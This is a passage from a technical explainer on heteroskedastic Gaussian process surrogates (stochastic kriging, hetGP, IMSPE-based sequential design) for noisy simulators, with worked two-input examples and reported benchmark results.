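The prediction at input 1 is $0.33 \times 1.0 + 0.43 \times 0.2$, which gives the single low-noise run at input 2 more weight than the average of the four noisy runs at input 1 itself. If the analyst ignored input 2, she would predict 0.5 at input 1 with variance 0.5. The noisy runs at input 1 improve the prediction at input 2 less, lowering its variance only from 0.20 to 0.18.

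### How precise a sample variance is

In practice she doesn't know the noise variances, and stochastic kriging uses the sample variances as if they were exact. For normal noise, a sample variance from $a$ replicates has relative standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{a-1}}.$$

For normal noise, the relative standard error of the sample variance is 141% with two replicates, 71% with five, 47% with ten and 26% with thirty. Reducing it to 10% takes 201 replicates. Heavier tails increase the error. If the excess kurtosis (a measure of tail weight that is 0 for a normal distribution) is 3, the error with five replicates rises from 71% to 105%.

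These errors go directly into the predictions. Suppose the four runs at input 1 happen to fall close together and give a sample variance of 1 instead of the true 4. With normal noise, a value that low or lower turns up about one time in seven. Even with the correct variance at input 2, the analyst would give the noisy runs at input 1 too much weight and predict 0.70 there instead of 0.41. She would also report a variance of 0.17, although the expected squared error of a prediction with those weights is 0.49.

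Ankenman and colleagues therefore recommend at least ten replicates at every input, so a budget of 500 runs covers at most 50 inputs. This requirement also makes some data unusable. Input 2 has only one run and so no sample variance, and if the analyst drops it, her variance there rises from 0.18 to 0.68. Large experiments have the same problem. *Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization* (2026) analyses a search for the best input that uses plug-in variances. The corrections needed for misjudged noise stay bounded if the number of replicates per input grows logarithmically with the size of the search, and diverge if it grows more slowly. The method also sets a minimum for the variance estimates, so that a few replicates that happen to be similar can't make an input look noiseless.

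Another gap is that sample variances exist only at inputs that have been run. To predict the spread of outputs elsewhere, Ankenman and colleagues fit a second Gaussian process to the sample variances, separately from the first. This second process has no noise term, so its surface passes through every estimate, including inaccurate ones. These errors matter because, as Baker and colleagues point out, people who use stochastic simulators often want to know the variability itself, whereas spatial statisticians usually treat measurement error as a nuisance. A health planner, for example, may care as much about how widely outbreaks vary as about their average size.

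### Treating the log variance as an unknown function

Neighbouring inputs usually have similar noise, so the variance estimate at one input can use information from those nearby. *Regression with Input-dependent Noise* (Goldberg, Williams and Bishop, 1998), published twelve years before stochastic kriging, does this by giving $\log r(x)$ its own Gaussian process prior. Modelling the logarithm keeps the variance positive, and the kernel expresses how smoothly the noise should change. The log variances at the data points become *latent variables*, unknowns that the analyst infers along with the rest of the model, and no input needs a replicate.

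The answer was hard to compute. Goldberg and colleagues sampled from the joint distribution of the two functions by alternately drawing each one given the current values of the other. They had to draw the noise levels one data point at a time, and they rejected about two-thirds of the values they proposed. On 60 points from a sine wave, with a noise standard deviation that rose steadily from 0.5 to 1.5, they ran 3,000 iterations and recovered the noise closely. But Binois and colleagues say that the computation per iteration is of order $N^4$ for $N$ data points. One of their epidemic experiments had 24,205 runs, so each iteration would take about 26 billion times as much computation as it does for 60 points.

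In *Most Likely Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Regression*, Kersting, Plagemann and colleagues (2007) replaced the sampling with a loop. They fitted a constant-noise model, estimated the noise level at each point from the gap between model and data, fitted a second Gaussian process to the logs of those levels, and refitted the first model with the resulting variances. They then repeated the cycle. The loop is much faster than sampling, but a cycle doesn't always improve the fit, and the procedure can oscillate. They saw this only occasionally, and only once the estimates were reasonably accurate. Each cycle still uses matrices with a row for every run.

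### From $N$ runs to $n$ inputs

Inverting an $N \times N$ matrix takes on the order of $N^3$ operations. Replication reduces this work because, when the noise variances are given, the $n$ averages lead to exactly the same predictions as all $N$ runs.

The two-input example shows why. With all five runs, the analyst has five weights to find, by solving five equations, $(K_N + \Sigma_N)\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{k}_N(x)$, where $\Sigma_N$ has each run's noise variance on its diagonal. The four runs at input 1 are interchangeable, so they must all get the same weight $w$. Let $w_2$ be the weight of the run at input 2. For a prediction at input 1, the equation for any of the four runs there is

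$$4w + 4w + 0.8\,w_2 = 1.$$

One $4w$ is the sum of the four weights times the prior variance, 1, and the other is a single weight times the noise variance, 4. Let $W = 4w$ be the total weight on input 1. The equation becomes $2W + 0.8\,w_2 = 1$, which is the top row of the two-input system. Splitting the total weight among $a$ runs divides the noise variance $r$ by $a$. *Adaptive Replication Strategies in Trust-Region-Based Bayesian Optimization of Stochastic Functions* (2025) describes $a$ runs at one input as equivalent to one normal observation with variance $r/a$.

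Binois and colleagues prove the general result with the Woodbury identity, a formula for inverting a large matrix that is the sum of a diagonal matrix and one with a simpler structure. The result also covers the likelihood, the probability density of the observed data under given parameter values, which the analyst maximises to estimate the parameters. Computing the likelihood requires both the average at each input and the sum of squared deviations from it, because those deviations contain the replicates' information about noise.

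Grouping replicates can greatly reduce computing time and memory. In *Chapter 10 Heteroskedasticity* of his textbook on surrogates, Gramacy fits a constant-noise model to 100 inputs with between 1 and 50 runs each. The fit takes 163 seconds when the software treats every run separately and 0.03 seconds when it groups the replicates, and the estimated length scales agree to all the digits shown. In the epidemic experiment, with 24,205 runs at 1,000 inputs, the full covariance matrix would take about 4.7 gigabytes and the reduced one takes 8 megabytes. Without replicates, $n = N$ and grouping saves nothing.

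### One likelihood for both functions

The *hetGP* model of Binois and colleagues combines this reduction with Goldberg's latent log variances. It needs only one latent variable per distinct input, so the epidemic experiment has 1,000 instead of 24,205.

To see how it learns the noise, write $r_i$ for the noise variance at input $i$, $S_i$ for the sum of squared deviations of its runs from their average, and $V = K_n + \mathrm{diag}(r_i/a_i)$ for the covariance matrix of the averages. The log likelihood of all $N$ runs is then

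$$\log L = -\tfrac12\Big[\log|V| + \bar{\mathbf{y}}^\top V^{-1}\bar{\mathbf{y}}\Big] - \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(a_i-1)\log r_i + \frac{S_i}{r_i}\Big] + \text{constant}.$$

The bracket with $V$ measures how well the averages fit a smooth surface with the proposed noise. The sum measures how well the proposed variances match the scatter among replicates. Each input's term in the sum, taken by itself, is largest at the sample variance, $r_i = S_i/(a_i - 1)$, which is the value stochastic kriging plugs in.

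An input with a single run has $a_i - 1 = 0$ and $S_i = 0$, so its scatter term vanishes. The run still affects the noise estimate through the other bracket, because a result far from the value predicted from neighbouring inputs is more plausible if the noise at that input is large. hetGP can therefore use inputs that stochastic kriging has to drop.

Maximising this likelihood over $n$ separate variances would overfit, because each $r_i$ could chase its own few data points. hetGP therefore ties them together with the second Gaussian process. Let $\lambda_i = r_i/\nu$ be the noise variance relative to the prior variance of $f$, and let $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ hold the latent variables. The model sets

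$$\log \boldsymbol{\lambda} = C_g\,(C_g + gA_n^{-1})^{-1}\,\boldsymbol{\delta},$$

where $C_g$ is the correlation matrix of the noise process, $A_n$ is the diagonal matrix of replicate counts and $g$ controls the amount of smoothing. This has the same form as the Gaussian process prediction for the mean, with $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ as the data and $g/a_i$ as its noise, so the smoothing moves heavily replicated inputs least.

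In the two-input example, suppose the latent variables start at the logs of the true variances, 4 and 0.25, with a correlation of 0.8 and $g = 1$. Smoothing changes the variances to 2.4 and 1.15. The log variance at the input with one run moves much further towards its neighbour's than the log variance at the input with four.

The joint objective adds the log density of the latent variables to the log likelihood of the runs:

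$$\log \tilde L = \log L - \tfrac12\Big[\log|V_g| + \boldsymbol{\delta}^\top V_g^{-1}\boldsymbol{\delta}\Big], \qquad V_g = \nu_g\,(C_g + gA_n^{-1}),$$

where $\nu_g$ is the variance of the noise process. The extra bracket makes jagged patterns of log variances costly. The analyst maximises $\log \tilde L$ over the length scales of both processes, $g$ and all the latent variables at once. Binois and colleagues solve for $\nu$ and $\nu_g$ directly and supply formulas for the derivatives, so a standard optimiser can do the rest, at order $n^3$ per step.

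They also prove that $g = 0$ and $\boldsymbol{\delta} = \log\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ at the global maximum, so no explicit smoothing remains there. By then the penalty has already made the log variances smooth. The smoothing step helps earlier, when the optimiser starts from rough variance estimates, and it ensures that an analyst who stops early still gets a smooth noise surface.

For an untried input, the second process predicts the log variance, and exponentiating gives $r(x)$. The variance for a new run is then $\sigma_n^2(x) + r(x)$. Both parts treat the fitted log variances as known, and Binois and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates convey less uncertainty than Goldberg's sampling would. (*Fully Bayesian Sequential Design for Heteroscedastic Stochastic Simulations* (2025) is a recent design method that restores that uncertainty.)

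### Tests of accuracy

Binois and colleagues tested the model on three problems. The smallest is a standard dataset of 133 acceleration readings from simulated motorcycle crashes, taken at 94 distinct times. The readings have little noise before the impact and a lot after it. Most times have only one reading and none has more than six, so stochastic kriging can't use the data. Over 300 random splits, with 90% of the readings for fitting and 10% for testing, hetGP and a constant-noise model had the same average squared error, 0.28 times the variance of the data. They differed on the *negative log predictive density*, which averages $-\log p(y)$ over the test readings, so lower is better. hetGP scored 4.26 and the constant-noise model 4.59, so hetGP gave a typical test reading a probability density about 39% higher. Two earlier latent-variance methods scored 4.32, which is too close to hetGP's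 score to rank the methods, especially since those figures come from another study.

Kersting and colleagues had seen the same pattern on four benchmark datasets, where modelling the noise changed the squared error by at most 0.01 and improved the log density score by 0.11 to 0.43. When data are plentiful relative to the length scale, many different weightings of nearby points give almost the same mean, so the main benefit of modelling the noise is a better estimate of uncertainty.

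The second problem is an inventory simulator, in which a company builds five products from eight parts. The inputs are the eight target stock levels, and the output is daily profit. Binois and colleagues ran the simulator ten times at each of 2,000 inputs, then fitted models to a random 1,000 of these inputs with between one and ten runs at each, and repeated this fifty times. They scored each model's mean and variance together. The heteroskedastic fits scored clearly better than the constant-noise ones at the 1,000 inputs they had not seen. They also scored better at the training inputs, when tested on the leftover replicates. There they even outperformed the plain average and sample variance of each input's own training runs, so using data from neighbouring inputs helped even where an input had runs of its own. Stopping the optimiser after 100 iterations made the fit more than 50 times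 faster and reduced accuracy very little.

For the epidemic model, they had a near-exact reference from a thousand runs at each of about 2,000 inputs. They fitted to 1,000 of these inputs: 500 with five runs each, 250 with ten, 150 with fifty and 100 with a hundred. They also gave inputs with nobody infected 100 replicates each, because the variance there is known to be zero. hetGP reproduced the main features of the noise surface, including the ridge where an outbreak may or may not take off. A surface drawn through the sample variances was much less accurate. Half the inputs had only five runs, fewer than the ten that Ankenman and colleagues recommend for stochastic kriging. Yet stochastic kriging's predicted means were also inaccurate at inputs with fifty or a hundred runs, where its variance estimates should have been good.

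All three tests come from hetGP's developers. A more recent comparison, in *Active Learning for Data-Efficient Calibration of Stochastic Simulation Models* (2026), had a similar result. On two test functions, a procedure that used hetGP had lower errors for both the mean and the noise than constant-noise models with or without replication. Modelling the noise took slightly longer than assuming it was constant. Omitting replication added far more time because the model had to handle many more distinct inputs.

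### How a fit goes wrong

With a latent variable for every input, the objective can have many *local optima*, settings that no small change improves but that are worse than some distant setting. Binois and colleagues refitted the motorcycle data from a thousand random starting points and found that some ended with implausibly high noise estimates. To choose a starting point themselves, they fit a constant-noise model, take the log of the mean squared residual at each input as the first guess for $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, and fit the noise process to those guesses before optimising everything together. This starting point did better than more than 99% of random ones, both on the motorcycle data and on a synthetic function with two inputs.

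A poor fit can also score well on the joint objective. Binois and Gramacy describe solutions with a high likelihood for the noise process and a low one for the mean, usually in data whose noise hardly varies. This can happen because, when the log variances all equal the noise process's mean, the density of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ grows without limit as $\nu_g$ shrinks towards zero, however badly the model fits the runs. To guard against this, the hetGP package compares $\log L$, without the extra bracket, with that of a constant-noise model. By default it returns the constant-noise model if its value is higher.

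The error that replicates do most to prevent is fitting noise as if it were signal, which makes the fitted mean follow the scatter. Gramacy fits a constant-noise model to the motorcycle data, and its mean wiggles before the impact, where the readings are almost flat. He suspects that the model fitted noise from after the impact as signal and, because it has only one length scale for the whole range, allowed the same wiggles everywhere.

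A heteroskedastic fit can also mistake signal for noise. Binois and colleagues took a sine curve with a sudden jump, gave it constant noise with variance 1, and ran it three times at each of 31 evenly spaced inputs. The kernel couldn't fit the jump, so hetGP raised the noise estimate around it. The fit was still better than a constant-noise one, because wide intervals are appropriate where the mean is uncertain. But an analyst who took the noise surface literally would wrongly conclude that the simulator was noisier near the jump. The false noise disappeared with more inputs or replicates there.

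*Oversmoothed variance* comes from assuming that noise changes more slowly than it does. By default, the hetGP package keeps the noise process's length scale between 1 and 100 times that of the mean. This makes fitting easier and often suits simulators, but Binois and Gramacy report an example where it is too restrictive, and users can turn it off. Oversmoothing is a danger in the epidemic model because the noise is exactly zero when nobody is infected but large at nearby inputs. A log variance also can't represent zero.

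Suppose heavy smoothing assigns the two inputs their average log variance, so that both get a variance of 1 instead of 4 and 0.25.

| | Predicted mean | Reported variance | Actual expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, correct noise | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Input 1, oversmoothed | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Input 2, correct noise | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Input 2, oversmoothed | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

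The errors grow at both inputs, but the reported variance is most misleading at input 1, where the noise is highest. A constant-noise model with $\tau^2 = 1$ would be wrong in exactly the same way.

### Checking a fit

The log density score is a good overall check because it penalises intervals that are too narrow as well as ones that are too wide. Squared error can't do this, since it ignores the predicted variance. For normal outputs, predicting four times the correct variance worsens the expected score by 0.32, and predicting a quarter of it worsens the score by 0.81, so the score penalises overconfidence more heavily. The analyst should compute the score on data that she left out of the fit. Leaving out single runs while their replicates stay in the fit tests predictions at inputs the surrogate was fitted to. To test predictions at new inputs, she has to leave out whole inputs with all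 their runs.

Interval coverage is easier to interpret, because about 95% of held-out runs should fall inside their 95% prediction intervals. With 100 independent held-out runs, the standard error of this percentage is about 2 points, so the check can detect only large failures. Overall coverage can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose the noise variance is 0.25 at half the inputs and 1.75 at the other half, and a model predicts the mean exactly but uses a noise variance of 1 everywhere. Its intervals cover nearly 100% of the runs at the low-noise inputs and 86% at the high-noise ones, so overall coverage is 93%, close to the 95% target. Computing coverage separately for groups of held-out runs, sorted by region or by the scatter of their replicates, would reveal the problem.

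Neither check shows whether a bad prediction comes from the mean or from the noise. Replicates can, because their deviations from their own average don't involve $f$. The deviation of one run from an average that includes it has variance $r_i(1 - 1/a_i)$, so the *standardised replicate residual* is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{y_{ij} - \bar y_i}{\sqrt{\hat r_i\,(1 - 1/a_i)}},$$

where $\hat r_i$ is now the variance from the fitted surrogate. If the noise surface is right, these residuals have variance 1 everywhere. A single input with few replicates says little, for the same reason that its sample variance does, so the analyst should pool inputs within a region and compute

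$$Q = \frac{\sum_i S_i/\hat r_i}{\sum_i (a_i - 1)}.$$

This ratio should be close to 1. For normal noise its standard error is $\sqrt{2/\sum_i(a_i-1)}$, or 0.07 for 100 inputs with five runs each.

Whether $Q$ is above or below 1 helps identify the cause of a poor fit. $Q$ is well above 1 when replicates scatter more than the model predicts, as happens when it has fitted noise as signal. Near the jump in the sine curve, $Q$ would be below 1, because the replicates scatter less than the inflated noise estimate implies. Oversmoothing gives values above 1 in the noisiest regions and below 1 in the least noisy. These checks work best on replicates held out of the fit, because fitting has already adjusted $\hat r_i$ to the scatter of the replicates it used.

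The simplest test for local optima is to refit from several starting points and compare the likelihoods. Binois and colleagues also suggest checking whether any latent variable ends up at the edge of the optimiser's search range. If one does, the range is too narrow, the starting point was poor, or the variances need more smoothing.

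## Deciding between a repeat and a new input

A fitted surrogate can guide the choice between repeating an old input and trying a new one. Binois and colleagues compare the two options by how much uncertainty about $f$ would remain after each.

### One number for the remaining uncertainty

The scale is the *integrated mean squared prediction error*, or IMSPE. It adds up the surrogate's variance for the noise-free mean over the whole input space $\mathcal{X}$:

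$$I_n = \int_{\mathcal{X}} \sigma_n^2(x)\,dx.$$

IMSPE leaves out the noise in future runs, since no choice of inputs can reduce it. The noise in past runs still affects IMSPE, because it limits how much we can learn about $f$ from them.

An analyst could approximate the integral by computing the variance at thousands of inputs, but there is an exact formula:

$$I_n = E - \operatorname{tr}(V^{-1}W).$$

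- $E = \int k(x,x)\,dx$ is the uncertainty before any runs. It equals the prior variance $\nu$ if every input is scaled to run from 0 to 1.
- $V$ is the covariance matrix of the $n$ averages, with $r_i/a_i$ added to each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix.
- $W$ has one entry for each pair of inputs, $W_{ij} = \int k(x_i,x)\,k(x_j,x)\,dx$. The entry is large when both inputs are informative about the same parts of the space.
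- The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it gives the total uncertainty that the runs have removed.

The formula comes from integrating the surrogate's variance term by term. For the squared exponential and the usual Matérn kernels, $W$ also has an exact formula, so IMSPE and its slope are quick enough to compute in a search for the best next input. Like the variance, IMSPE does not depend on the outputs, so the analyst can compare candidate runs before making them.

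In the two-input example, suppose the two inputs are the whole input space, so the integrals become sums. Then $E = 2$, the trace is 1.49, and IMSPE is 0.51, the sum of the two variances found earlier, 0.33 and 0.18.

### Where the sixth run belongs

Input 1 has noise variance 4 and four runs, and input 2 has noise variance 0.25 and one run. Where should the next run go?

An analyst who estimates each input only from its own average would choose input 1. A fifth run there lowers the variance of its average by 0.2, from 1 to 0.8, while a second run at input 2 lowers the variance there by only 0.125, from 0.25 to 0.125.

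Under the Gaussian process, a repeat at input $k$ changes one diagonal entry of $V$, from $r_k/a_k$ to $r_k/(a_k+1)$. Binois and colleagues show that $V^{-1}$ then gains the matrix

$$B_k = \frac{\mathbf{v}_k \mathbf{v}_k^\top}{a_k(a_k+1)/r_k - (V^{-1})_{kk}},$$

where $\mathbf{v}_k$ is the $k$th column of $V^{-1}$, and IMSPE falls by $\operatorname{tr}(B_k W)$. In the example, this reverses the choice.

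| Next run | Fall with separate averages | Gaussian process: fall at input 1 | Gaussian process: fall at input 2 | Gaussian process: total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.003 | 0.028 |
| Input 2 | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.077 | 0.104 |

A run at quiet input 2 is almost four times as useful. It even improves the prediction at input 1 slightly more than another run at input 1 would.

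The reason is easier to see in an equivalent formula for the fall in IMSPE. Let $c_n(x,x')$ be the covariance between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ that remains after the runs so far. One more run at $x'$ then lowers IMSPE by

$$\Delta(x') = \frac{\int c_n(x,x')^2\,dx}{\sigma_n^2(x') + r(x')}.$$

The numerator measures how much uncertainty is linked to the value at $x'$, and the denominator is the variance of the new output. The fraction is 0.119/4.33 for input 1 and 0.045/0.43 for input 2. Knowing $f$ exactly at input 1 would reduce uncertainty more than knowing it exactly at input 2, but a single run at input 1 is too noisy to reduce it much.

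The separate averages lead to a different choice because they overstate the uncertainty at input 1. The variance there is 1 under the separate averages but 0.33 under the surrogate, which also uses the prior and the run at input 2. The prior alone is enough to reverse the choice. With no correlation between the inputs, the falls would be 0.056 for input 1 and 0.089 for input 2. The correlation widens this gap.

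The best place for the next run isn't always a quiet input. If the prior variance were 10 instead of 1, with the same correlation and noise, the prior and the neighbour would provide much less information about input 1 relative to its own runs. The next run should then go to input 1, with a fall of 0.131 against 0.118.

### When a repeat beats every new input

The formula for $\Delta$ holds for untried inputs as well as for repeats, so the analyst can compare them directly. Let $k^*$ be the best input to repeat. Binois and colleagues prove that repeating it is the best next step if every untried input $\tilde x$ satisfies

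$$r(\tilde x) \;\ge\; \frac{\int c_n(x,\tilde x)^2\,dx}{\operatorname{tr}(B_{k^*}W)} - \sigma_n^2(\tilde x).$$

They write the numerator in terms of $V$ and $W$, but it is the same quantity. The right-hand side is the noise level at which a run at $\tilde x$ would be exactly as useful as the best repeat. For a repeat to be the better choice, the noise has to reach that level at every untried input, so one unexplored region with low noise can be enough to favor a new input.

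In the two-input example, if the analyst has run input 1 four times and has not yet run input 2, a fifth run at input 1 would lower the summed variance by 0.091. A first run at input 2 would lower it by $0.622/(0.68 + r)$, where $r$ is the noise variance at input 2. The new input is therefore better when the two inputs are equally noisy, and the repeat is better only if $r$ is at least 6.15, about one and a half times the noise variance at input 1.

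Binois and colleagues illustrate the condition with five runs on a line and two possible noise functions that are equal at the five inputs and differ only between them. The best next run is a repeat of the second input under one function, but a new input at about 0.32 under the other, which is quieter in places. The choice thus depends on the noise at inputs that the analyst has never run. Sample variances at the five inputs could not distinguish the two cases, so she needs a surrogate to predict the noise elsewhere.

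The condition can also hold when the noise is the same everywhere. Binois and colleagues find that repeats then fall most often at the edges of the input space.

### Dividing runs among fixed inputs

Suppose the analyst has already settled on $n$ inputs and only has to divide $N$ runs among them. Ankenman and colleagues gave the answer when they introduced stochastic kriging:

$$a_i^* \approx N\,\frac{\sqrt{r_i\,C_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sqrt{r_j\,C_j}}, \qquad C_i = (V^{-1}WV^{-1})_{ii}.$$

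The square root comes from treating the number of runs as continuous. Adding runs at input $i$ then lowers IMSPE at the rate $r_iC_i/a_i^2$. At the best split, this rate is the same for every input, since otherwise moving runs from one input to another would lower IMSPE further. Setting the rates equal makes $a_i$ proportional to $\sqrt{r_iC_i}$.

Without $C_i$, the formula would give each input runs in proportion to its noise standard deviation, as Neyman allocation does when all runs cost the same. $C_i$ adjusts this for how much the surrogate's predictions depend on each input. If $w_i(x)$ is the weight of input $i$'s average in the prediction at $x$, then $C_i = \int w_i(x)^2\,dx$. An isolated input has a large $C_i$ because predictions over a wide area depend on it. Predictions near a tight cluster depend on several inputs, so making one input's average more precise helps less.

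The five runs in the example happen to be split in proportion to the noise standard deviations, which are 2 and 0.5. But $C_1$ is 0.119 and $C_2$ is 0.720, so the formula gives 3.1 runs to input 1 and 1.9 to input 2. These weights depend on the split, so the analyst has to recalculate them. After a few rounds the split settles at about 1.8 and 3.2. The best split in whole numbers is two and three, which lowers the IMSPE from 0.511 to 0.415.

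With a large budget, the correction in this example almost disappears. For 500 runs, the formula gives about 3.9 runs at input 1 for each run at input 2. Each average is then so precise that the prediction at an input depends almost entirely on that input's own runs.

The formula only allocates runs among a given set of inputs, so it can't be used to find new ones. It can also assign an input fewer total runs than it has already had. This happened at some low-noise inputs when Binois and colleagues used the formula to place another 105 runs across 21 evenly spaced inputs that already had five runs each. They therefore used the surrogate to choose the runs one at a time.

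### Looking several runs ahead

Choosing all the inputs and repeat counts at the start would be an enormous search, even for someone who knew the kernel and the noise. A sequential design begins with a small set of runs, fits the surrogate, picks the run that lowers IMSPE most, and refits with the result. (Choosing many runs at once, without seeing results in between, needs a different search.)

The refit has to be fast because it happens after every run. The optimiser starts from the previous estimates, except for the latent log variance at the input just run. Binois and colleagues start that at a weighted average of the noise process's prediction and an estimate from the runs at that input, with more weight on the more precise value. Early in the design, they also occasionally restart the optimiser from other points, because it gets stuck in a poor fit more easily when the dataset is small.

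Looking only one run ahead can lead to a poor choice between a repeat and a new input. A new input may seem unhelpful after one noisy run but prove useful after three repeats. Repeating an existing input now may also let the analyst delay adding a new one until they can place it better.

Planning every future run would take too much computation, so Binois and colleagues consider a restricted set of plans. For a *horizon* of $h$, with $h$ at least 1, each plan covers the next run and the $h$ runs after it, with exactly one run at a new input and the rest repeats. There are $h+1$ plans, one for each position of the new input. The method chooses the best available input at every step and calculates the IMSPE at the end of each plan. If the plan with the lowest IMSPE begins with the new input, the analyst runs that input now; otherwise she makes a repeat. She then discards the rest of the plan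 and plans again once she has the result.

In one of their examples, with $h = 3$, the best plan repeats three different inputs before trying a new one, so the next run is a repeat. *Active Learning for Data-Efficient Calibration of Stochastic Simulation Models* uses the same scheme with a different measure of uncertainty, and in one of its examples the best plan tries a new input and then repeats it three times.

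The method has two special cases. With $h = 0$, it compares the best repeat with the best new input and chooses the repeat if the two are nearly tied. With $h = -1$, it always searches for a new input, although the search can still end on an existing input at the edge of the input space.

Longer horizons usually lead to more repeats, because all but one of the plans begin with a repeat. The tendency is weak, since a longer horizon also leaves more steps in which a new input can prove useful. Binois and colleagues often found that a new input was best whatever the horizon.

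They offer two rules for changing the horizon during the design:

- *Target* aims for a chosen ratio $\rho$ of distinct inputs to runs. If $n/N$ is above $\rho$ and the last run was at a new input, the horizon goes up by one. If $n/N$ is below $\rho$ and the last run was a repeat, the horizon goes down by one, but never below $-1$. In all other cases it stays the same. A target of 0.2 means five runs per distinct input on average.
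- *Adapt* calculates the ideal counts $a_i^*$ from the stochastic kriging formula with the current noise estimates, and compares them with the actual counts. Each input has a shortfall, which is zero if it already has enough runs. The rule picks one of these shortfalls at random and uses it as the next horizon, so large shortfalls encourage repeats.

Target controls the amount of computation needed to fit the surrogate, which depends on the number of distinct inputs. Adapt is designed for accuracy and may produce many repeats or few.

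### Accuracy for the mean and for the noise

Binois and colleagues first tried the horizons on a wavy function of one input whose noise standard deviation varies between 0.1 and 2.1. Each design started with 10 inputs and grew to 500 runs. Moving from $h = -1$ to $h = 0$ cut the share of distinct inputs by more than half without making the predictions worse. The most accurate designs came from $h = 4$ and from Adapt, which ran some of its only 60 distinct inputs up to 30 times. They meant the test as an illustration, and small differences in accuracy between the rules could be luck.

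A larger experiment gives firmer evidence. They drew 1,000 random pairs of a mean function and a noise function, again with one input, and gave five strategies 200 runs each:

1. a constant-noise model with one run at each of 200 evenly spaced inputs;
2. hetGP with the same 200 single runs;
3. hetGP with 40 evenly spaced inputs and a random number of runs, from one to ten, at each;
4. a constant-noise model that started with 40 single runs and chose the rest by IMSPE;
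5. hetGP that started with 40 single runs and chose the rest by IMSPE, with $h = 0$.

The sequential hetGP design predicted the mean best, and hetGP with random repeats came second. The difference between them was far too consistent across 1,000 repetitions to be chance. The two constant-noise strategies came next and did not differ significantly from each other, so choosing runs one at a time helped little when the model could not learn where the noise was. HetGP with 200 single runs came last, so modelling uneven noise without any repeats predicted the mean less well here than assuming constant noise.

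The replication tests in *Active Learning for Data-Efficient Calibration* don't include that last comparison. They always used repeats with hetGP, so they can't show how well it would have done without repeats.

The top two strategies switched places when judged on noise. **Spreading repeats at random gave the best estimates of the noise variance, and the sequential design came second.** The order was the same when Binois and colleagues scored the predicted mean and variance together.

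The likely reason is that IMSPE treats the current noise estimates as exact, so it ignores how much a run would improve them. In the two-input example, a second run at input 2 would give the first direct information about the noise there, but the fall of 0.104 counts only what the run would reveal about $f$. If the noise estimate at an input is too low, a sequential design may also send repeats elsewhere and leave the error uncorrected. Random repeats are inefficient for estimating the mean, but they measure the noise across the whole input range.

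The result may hold only for simple problems. Forty evenly spaced inputs cover a line well but would leave large gaps in five or eight dimensions. Binois and colleagues expect the sequential design to perform better there.

### How many repeats a simulator needs

On the epidemic model, repeats mainly saved time. Binois and colleagues began with 10 single runs, let each rule choose 490 more, and repeated the experiment 30 times. With $h = -1$, 99% of the design points had no repeat, and the procedure took 812 seconds on average. With $h = 0$, the share fell to 50% and the time to 473 seconds. Every rule with a longer lookahead, including Target and Adapt, took between 257 and 306 seconds. The extra planning added very little time compared with the time saved by fitting fewer distinct inputs.

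The rules predicted the mean about equally well, probably because the average outbreak size changes smoothly across the input space. They differed more on the joint score for mean and variance, where $h = 4$ and Target did best. All the rules concentrated runs at inputs where the outbreak may or may not take off. Short horizons placed tight groups of slightly different inputs there, while long horizons repeated a single input in place of each group.

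The inventory simulator, where the signal is stronger relative to the noise, gave the opposite result. The best predictions came from $h = -1$, which makes the fewest repeats. Each design started with 100 inputs and about 500 runs, and grew to 2,000 runs. Target with a ratio of 0.2 explored far too little. Adapt eventually matched $h = -1$, with 1,086 distinct inputs on average. It took 682 minutes of computing time, compared with 183 for Target.

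Five runs per input worked well for the epidemic and badly for the inventory, so an analyst who doesn't know which case she is in has good reason to prefer Adapt, unless fitting the surrogate is too slow. The inventory test also suggests that a good design can save many runs. The sequential designs averaged a score of 3.5 (higher is better) with 2,000 runs, while randomly replicated designs in the earlier study needed about 5,000 runs to reach their best average of 3.3. The sequential scores varied more, however, and the worst was 2.4, compared with 2.8 in the earlier study.

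All these designs aim for accuracy over the whole input space, which some analysts don't need. *Active Learning for Data-Efficient Calibration* deals with *calibration*, the search for parameter values that make a simulator match real observations. It keeps the lookahead scheme, Target and Adapt, but replaces IMSPE with a criterion that measures the remaining uncertainty about which parameter values fit. On a test problem with one unknown parameter, the runs chosen by IMSPE under Adapt covered 99% of the parameter's range. The runs chosen by the calibration criterion covered 13%, around the values that fitted the data, and gave a more accurate answer.

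### Choosing from a fixed list

The methods so far search a continuous space for new inputs. *Fully Bayesian Sequential Design for Heteroscedastic Stochastic Simulations* instead chooses from a fixed list of candidates. Candidates stay on the list after being picked, so the method repeats an input by picking it again. An evaluator with a test suite faces a similar choice at each step between running a new item and rerunning an old one.

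The method also deals with a weakness of IMSPE, which relies on a single estimate of the kernel and the noise. It draws 500 plausible sets of parameters and log variances from their joint distribution given the data. For each candidate, it adds the average variance that would remain under those 500 sets to the variance between the means they predict. Ordinary IMSPE has only the first term. The second is large when several quite different surfaces fit the data, and a good next run helps to decide between them. Both terms are averages over the list, so no integral is needed.

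How much the second quantity matters depends on the budget. In a test with one input, its share of the total fell below 10% after about 40 sequential runs. With five inputs, it was still above 15% after 200. The comparisons with hetGP under Adapt, each repeated 100 times, follow the same pattern:

| Inputs | Candidates | Total runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151 | 116 | Both methods did well |
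| 2 | 441 | 171 | hetGP had the lowest error for the mean, the fully Bayesian method for the noise |
| 5 | 900 | 250 | The fully Bayesian method had the lowest error for both |

In the two-input test, hetGP probably predicted the mean better because it sampled more new inputs. With the horizon fixed at 3 or 4, which favours repeats, its error was notably larger. hetGP's intervals for the mean were too narrow and covered the truth less than 95% of the time, while the fully Bayesian intervals came close to 95%. A constant-noise version of the fully Bayesian method also sampled many new inputs. It predicted the mean better than two of the methods that modelled uneven noise, even though its noise estimates were much worse. This test and the 1,000-repetition experiment both show that a design can be good for estimating the mean and poor for estimating the noise, or the reverse.

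The extra care makes the method slower than hetGP. A complete design took 2 minutes with one input, 10 with two and 81 with five. The added time matters little when each run is slow, as in earthquake simulation, the method's intended use, where a single run can take more than 30 hours of processor time. There, the method chose 200 runs from 720 building designs, after 20 initial ones. The noise was low, and the method ran most of the selected designs only once.

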